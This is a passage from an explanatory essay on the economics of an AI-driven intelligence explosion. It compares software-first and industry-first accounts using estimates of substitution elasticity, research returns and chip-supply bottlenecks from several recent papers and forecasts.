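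For growth to accelerate, each improvement in technology must automate enough of the tasks left to people to raise the ceiling on research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose σ is 0.5, there is no crowding, and each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. The ceiling must then more than double each time software efficiency doubles, so the share of tasks left to people must fall by more than 29 percent each time, for example from 50 percent to just under 35, then just under 25, then just under 18. If the share falls by 40 percent each time, each doubling of efficiency takes 28 percent less time than the one before, but if it falls by only 20 percent, each takes 28 percent longer.

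This calculation assumes that only human labor is scarce. With a fixed stock of chips, AI labor can be scarce too. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 1,000. Once AI can do half of the research tasks, the company has 2,000 researchers' worth of labor. Teaching AI the other half adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Only more efficient software or more chips would help.

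Tadepalli (2026) quantifies these two requirements for AI software research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. One number is how many times the supply of AI labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the other is how many times the ceiling set by people doubles. Both must exceed 1, so a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
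|---|---|---|
| Supply of AI labor (efficiency) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Ceiling set by people (capability) | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Tadepalli's simulation draws all its inputs at random, and both conditions hold in 49 percent of draws. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws, and its rate of progress is the largest source of uncertainty. Software progress sustains itself in none of the draws where efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth, and in 85 percent of those where it is in the fastest fifth. On these estimates, AI is learning new research tasks quickly enough, and the main doubt is the old one, whether the return to software research exceeds 1.

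The estimate of the ceiling rests on weaker evidence than the estimate of efficiency. Tadepalli combines METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete with an assumption about how many research tasks take a week, a month or longer. Tadepalli also assumes that AI will keep advancing to longer tasks at the recent pace and that no essential part of research will remain beyond it. The estimate leaves out the compute that experiments need and covers only work done on a computer. Nobody has a comparable measure of how quickly robots are taking over tasks in fabs or on building sites.

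### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the history of American industry to try to determine how much bottlenecks matter in practice. Their paper is a draft, and they describe its numbers as preliminary. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and set σ at 0.3.

Part of their evidence for a low σ comes from computers. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen. Aghion and colleagues compare computing with power generation. Economic growth has not accelerated even though machines calculate about 100 billion times as fast as they did in the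 Second World War. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, the country's productivity would have grown 87 percent less between then and 2023. Most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks.

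They then ask how much richer the economy would be if AI did certain tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed.

| What AI does infinitely well | Share of GDP | Gain in GDP if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software does now | 2% | less than 1% | 2% |
| Half of all paid work, roughly the cognitive half | 33% | 18% | 50% |

These gains are far too small to sustain an economic loop. If spending on chips rose in proportion to GDP, an 18 percent gain would add as much computing capacity as about two months of growth at the recent pace. The calculation leaves out what the replaced office workers would do next. If they moved into construction and manufacturing, the gain would be larger but would still happen only once.

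When Jones and Tonetti let automation and research speed each other up, growth accelerates, but slowly. In a version that continues the historical pattern for American business as a whole, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant, and growth reaches just 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In a second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls back to a low rate instead. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

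The second version is supposed to be extreme, but its machines improve only 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do, which is much slower than AI chips and software have been improving. Bayesian Investor also objects to the timing in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones allows. The historical data are also shaky, because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, machines in American business improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6.

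Their dates therefore deserve less weight than their explanation of why growth is slow, which would still hold if machines improved faster. If people keep doing a fixed set of tasks, it doesn't matter much to growth whether the machines doing everything else improve by 10 percent a year or 1,000 percent.

Epoch AI's GATE model also has bottlenecks but gives much faster growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that output can grow more than 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent, which they call "explosive", requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent. With frictions, such as uncertain investors and workers who can't change jobs, growth is still 12 percent when AI does 40 percent of tasks.

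GATE uses a σ of about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's value, and assumes enormous investment. By its calculations, the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Its default settings predict 23 percent growth in 2027, a forecast that Potlogea and Ho themselves consider far too aggressive.

Growth of 20 percent a year is also different from growth that keeps accelerating. With σ at 0.6 and AI doing 30 percent of tasks, output can reach at most about 2.4 times what people could produce alone. An economy could grow 20 percent a year for almost five years before reaching that limit, but it would then stall unless AI had taken over more tasks. The two models therefore differ less on bottlenecks than on how quickly investment and automation will proceed.

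### One manual step in the chip supply chain

Suppose robots do 95 percent of the work of making chips, and technicians do the other 5 percent, a single step such as assembling lithography machines. The robots then increase the capacity of every other step a hundredfold, while the number of technicians stays the same.

| Elasticity between steps | Increase in chip output | Highest possible increase |
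|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79-fold | none |
| 0.5 | 17-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 0 | none | none |

The bottom of the table seems more realistic for a physical production line, at least for the first few years. A fab can't make up for a missing lithography machine with more wafer-cleaning equipment. With more time, engineers can redesign the process. For example, they can sometimes print fine patterns with older machines by exposing each wafer several times. The elasticity is therefore probably low at first and higher later.

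With an elasticity of 0.5, the manual step would grow from 5 percent of the cost of a chip to about 84 percent, because everything else would be so much cheaper. Chipmakers could pay technicians far more, hire and train many new ones, and spend heavily on robots to help them. This wouldn't guarantee that the step gets automated, but such an expensive step would attract more effort than any ordinary 5 percent of the work.

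If the step does stay manual, it changes the condition for acceleration. Extra output no longer buys extra chips, so automating final output and general research stops contributing to the supply of AI labor. Only two terms remain:

1·fS + 5·fH > 1

With software fully automated and 5 percent of hardware research automated, the sum is still 1.25. Growth could still accelerate through better replacement chips. A manual step in production would slow this process and make it depend on fewer feedback loops, but would not stop it.

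A manual step in hardware research could limit growth more. If people have to run some of the tests on real wafers and nothing can replace that work, hardware research can't go much faster than they do, however many AI engineers propose new designs. The hardware term then drops out as well, leaving software research, which reaches 1 only if AI does all of it. A few hundred people on a research line could therefore affect growth more than many thousands on building sites.

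Even then, the number of people doing the manual step can grow. If chipmakers train 10 percent more lithography technicians each year, they can eventually make 10 percent more chips each year. If software research is fully automated and has a return of 0.7, AI research labor would then grow by about 37 percent a year. That rate would depend on how quickly the technicians learn their trade.

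## What do software-first and industry-first accounts predict?

Researchers who use similar equations expect very different futures because they disagree about which feedback loop will become strong first. In a software-first account, AI research speeds up inside a few companies while fabs, power plants and most workplaces change little. In an industry-first account, AI has to spread through the economy and add a lot of hardware before AI progress can keep accelerating.

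### How attention moved to software

The modern debate was at first about growth in the whole economy. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson examined whether advanced AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023. Both works were mainly about AI that could do most kinds of human work, in factories as well as laboratories.

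According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 split software and hardware research into many tasks and calculated how quickly AI would go from doing 20 percent of them to doing them all. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted that AI would reach general human ability in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

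In 2025 the emphasis moved to software alone. Forethought's simulation held the chip supply constant and let only software improve. Chan and colleagues also concentrate on software, because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new hardware usually requires years of construction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute would grow about a millionfold in a decade without a software loop and about a trillionfold with one.

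### Three explosions

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the software loop first, then the chip-technology loop, then the production loop, with the earlier loops still running when the later ones start. An explosion could therefore come from software alone, from software and chip technology together, or from all three loops, which they call the full stack.

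| | Software only | Software and chip technology | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI takes over | AI research | also chip research | also building and running fabs, from mining onward |
| Longest main delay | about 3 months to train a new model | many months to adopt a design and make the chips | years to build new fabs |
| Chance that progress accelerates | about 50% | about 75% | about 90% |
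| Room before physical limits | 12 orders of magnitude | 18 | 23 |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. The estimates are judgments rather than measurements and leave out regulation and conflict. The full-stack figure is the highest because robots that can build everything can also build more robots.

Each column adds a loop to the one before, and adding loops will not stop software progress that can accelerate by itself, so the odds in one column can be subtracted from those in the next. The differences imply a 50 percent chance that software is enough, 25 percent that acceleration also needs automated chip research, 15 percent that it also needs automated production, and 10 percent that it doesn't happen. Even people who take the production loop seriously may therefore think it unlikely that acceleration has to wait for automated production. But these odds concern only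 whether progress speeds up, so a short burst of software progress counts as much as a long one.

The room for improvement is more speculative than the table suggests. For software, Davidson and colleagues assume that training an AI as capable as a top human expert will at first take 10^29 calculations, while a human brain learns with about 10^24. This gap accounts for five of the twelve orders of magnitude, and the other seven are a guess about how much better a machine could learn than a brain.

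The estimate of five orders of magnitude for chip production is based on the available energy. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface would be about 5,000 terawatts, or about 170,000 times the 30 gigawatts that the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need. So five orders of magnitude is about right if chips get all of that energy, and too high if factories and robots need much of it. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

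### Gradual, bumpy or rapid

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. They measure progress in jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each a roughly 1,000-fold increase in effective compute.

In the gradual scenario, software and chip research are both too weak to accelerate progress. AI improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 while people and robots build more fabs, and progress becomes extremely fast only much later. In the bumpy scenario, software improves very quickly for about one GPT-sized jump and then slows. After a long wait, better chips and new factories start another acceleration. In the rapid scenario, software improves by at least two GPT-sized jumps within months. The resulting AI is so good at engineering that it shortens the delays in chipmaking, and hardware starts driving progress before anyone notices software slowing.

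Forethought's central estimates, under which r falls below 1 after only two of the twelve orders of magnitude, fit the bumpy scenario better than the rapid one. The rapid scenario would require a higher r, or one that falls more slowly at first.

Davidson and colleagues also think effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as now. For software, they point out that a company can test some improvements to a finished model within a day. But the known improvements of this kind are worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, or two to five doublings. After those, AI would have to keep discovering new ones or wait for the next training run.

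### The industry-first case

Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will have most of its effect by doing ordinary work. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work in the United States rose 1.9 percent a year. They attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to research, split evenly between private and public research. More machinery per worker explains about half of the growth, and much of the rest came from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge.

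The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labor overall as on research labor. Erdil and Barnett estimate that one percent more labor raises output by 0.6 percent, roughly five times the effect of one percent more research. If a country used AI to multiply its research labor by a thousand, their figures imply that output would rise about 2.3-fold, or eightfold with the higher estimate of research's value that they take from Bloom and colleagues. The same amount of AI could instead multiply all labor about 50-fold and raise output tenfold, if it could do every kind of work.

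Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before other jobs. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six require nothing more than abstract reasoning, and only one of those is among the five most important. Researchers also handle equipment, coordinate with colleagues and manage projects that last for years. Erdil and Barnett expect that by the time AI can do all this, it will already have taken over the jobs of much of the ordinary workforce. In their view, several disruptive waves of automation would come before any explosion in science or economic growth, and the AI progress behind those waves would come mainly from more compute.

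They accept that the loop in AI software itself would be about as likely as not to accelerate if it needed only researchers' effort. They expect it to stall because it also needs experiments. They concede that the elasticity they use, which comes from American factories, is a stand-in because nobody has a good estimate for AI.

The growth figures are strong evidence about where AI will be valuable, but much weaker evidence about what will speed up AI. The return to research is much higher for AI software than for the whole economy, so an average over all research provides little evidence about the one kind that improves the AI doing it. Medical science is also a poor model for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent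 in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Erdil and Barnett expected AI to automate this work late, so the rise is earlier than their account suggests, although the last parts of the work could still take a long time to automate.

### The software-first case

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has built one of the most detailed software-first models. In the model's first stage, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the judgment needed to choose experiments and learn from them. This stage ends with a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which makes human AI researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself without them.

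The model does include the need for experiments. After AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the programs have to wait for chips. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so the fastest runs usually depend on what AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity", which requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. This is the same comparison as the one between λ and β, except that the gains come from AI choosing better experiments rather than from adding researchers. In some runs taste improves too slowly, and the explosion fizzles until the company gets more compute.

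*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed how the model dates the first stage, now giving the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August, with a doubling time of five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in spring 2028.

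The August version also made the simulated company train a new model before it could benefit from better algorithms, which slowed the later stages. That version still leaves out automated chip research and chip production. Halstead corrected for this by capping how long AI would take to get from automating coding to matching top experts at nearly everything, giving equal weight to caps of two, five and ten years and to no cap. Lifland sped up his own forecast for similar reasons. So even in a software-first forecast, hardware and robots complete the acceleration if software progress stalls.

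METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecast within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Before METR's estimate, even their most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

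Their forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for automated coding, an easier milestone, was mid-2032. Forecasts should change with new evidence, but a change this large also shows how much the model depends on a few uncertain inputs.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes one of those inputs. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's staff, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep using the latest AI. He calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3, far below seven. That figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, though, because the question compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2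 rather than with no AI.

### How each side answers the other

The best argument for software first is that companies can train new models faster than they can build fabs. Suppose every job became automatable on the same day. With three-month training runs, a company could train eight generations of models in two years, probably before the first new fab opened. Software would then drive most of the early progress even if the industrial loop were stronger in the long run.

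Erdil and Barnett can reply that eight generations of software are worth little if the company runs out of useful experiments after the first few. If the loop stalls at a tenfold gain, it will have provided only as much as a chip supply growing 2.5-fold a year does in two and a half years. Any further progress would then require more chips.

A lack of data could also limit how widely the gains spread. In biology, for example, AI may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Tadepalli therefore objects to assuming that AI that is superhuman at AI research will soon be superhuman at everything else. METR measured progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, so its report is not evidence on whether that would happen. Someone could accept the argument for the entire software loop and still expect biology, construction and chip manufacturing to lag by years.

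Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and eventually transform society. But they think people and organizations will change more slowly than AI does, and that this will determine how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform such processes, for instance by replacing some trials with simulations.

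Slow organizations are a bigger problem for the industry-first account than for the software-first one. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for customers to reorganize or governments to approve a building. The economic and production loops depend on thousands of firms, utilities and regulators. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organizations change slowly, an industrial acceleration would be slow to start, and very capable AI could exist for years in an economy that looks fairly normal.

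Their other argument does apply to the software loop. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Chan and colleagues cite an AI-written paper that passed peer review, but only at a workshop, where standards are lower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Those tasks also had checkable answers, so the results can't show whether AI has the judgment that open-ended research needs.

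### Who would hold the decisive assets

In a software explosion, the decisive assets are existing chips and the best algorithms. Davidson and colleagues think that it would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI compute is located, and that a single country or even a single company could end up with the power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that faster progress widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. By one benchmark index, Chinese models trail American ones by about four months. If American progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, those four months would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace.

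Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. Within a country, automating the work of government could let leaders seize power with fewer people's cooperation.

A lead in algorithms is easier to lose than a lead in chips, because a thief can copy algorithms. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the trained model. China and the United States would then have the same software, and the country with more chips could run more AI researchers. The August update gave 12 percent as a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute. Within the United States, Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public models, although its research seems less automated than Anthropic's,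 which is some evidence that the leaders' advantage does not yet help them get further ahead.

If acceleration also needs better chips, it depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These companies could slow down everyone who controls the AI, even without controlling it themselves. A full-stack explosion would spread power further, to whoever has mines, power plants, construction firms and factories. Davidson and colleagues expect China and the Gulf states to play a larger part in that case, because they can build quickly and have more permissive rules.

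### What would move first

None of these authors has published a complete list of predictions, but their arguments imply roughly the following.

| | Software only | Software, then chip technology | Industry first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress | speeds up first, even with few new chips | speeds up, then slows until better chips arrive | follows the growth of compute |
| Chip output | stays near its old trend at first | similar numbers of chips, but much better ones | rises early and keeps rising |
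| Power use | stays near its old trend at first | rises less than computing capacity | rises with chips and factories |
| Robot numbers | rise late | rise late | rise before growth is fastest |
| GDP | changes little at first | changes little at first | rises early, as AI takes over ordinary jobs |

So far, the order of events looks more like software first. AI progress at Anthropic has sped up, while computing capacity from new chips is growing more slowly than in 2023 and few humanoid robots do industrial work. But the leading companies' own compute has grown much faster than the world's, and an industry-first forecaster would also expect software to improve quickly under those conditions.

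The memory shortage may provide a better test. If it limits the leading companies' compute through 2027 and their algorithms still improve faster each quarter, that would favor the software-first account. If algorithmic progress slows along with the chip supply, that would favor Erdil and Barnett. Outsiders can partly track algorithmic progress through prices. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A dollar buys only about 30 percent more computing power each year, so cheaper chips explain little of the decline. Software probably explains most of the rest, although competition and lower profit margins also reduce prices.

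Another sign is how companies divide their chips between research and customers. If the value lies in ordinary work, a company should sell most of its computing power. A company with a strong software loop has a reason to keep more chips for its own research, even when customers would pay well for them. Companies still need customers' money to buy more chips, so a growing share for research would be stronger evidence of such a loop if they were also turning down revenue.

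The order in which jobs disappear may be less useful than it seems for deciding between the two accounts. Erdil and Barnett would look wrong if AI companies stopped needing human researchers while people still did most office work. But Lifland and colleagues expect only a short time between AI that can do all AI research and AI that can do all white-collar work. If employers adopt AI slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, office jobs could survive in either case. Testing whether AI can do those jobs would be more useful than counting how many people still have them.

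If chips improved much faster than before without new fabs, that would suggest the chip-technology loop was operating. For the production loop, the number of robots in mines, on building sites and in fabs is a more useful measure than total robot shipments. Shorter construction times for new plants would also be evidence of that loop. A full-stack acceleration would be hard to hide because it would need so much electricity.

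GDP is a poor early sign of acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that official statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Jones and Tonetti forecast a slow acceleration in which output in 2040 is only 4 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Over 14 years, that adds about 0.3 points to growth each year, roughly the amount Epoch AI estimates the statistics already miss.
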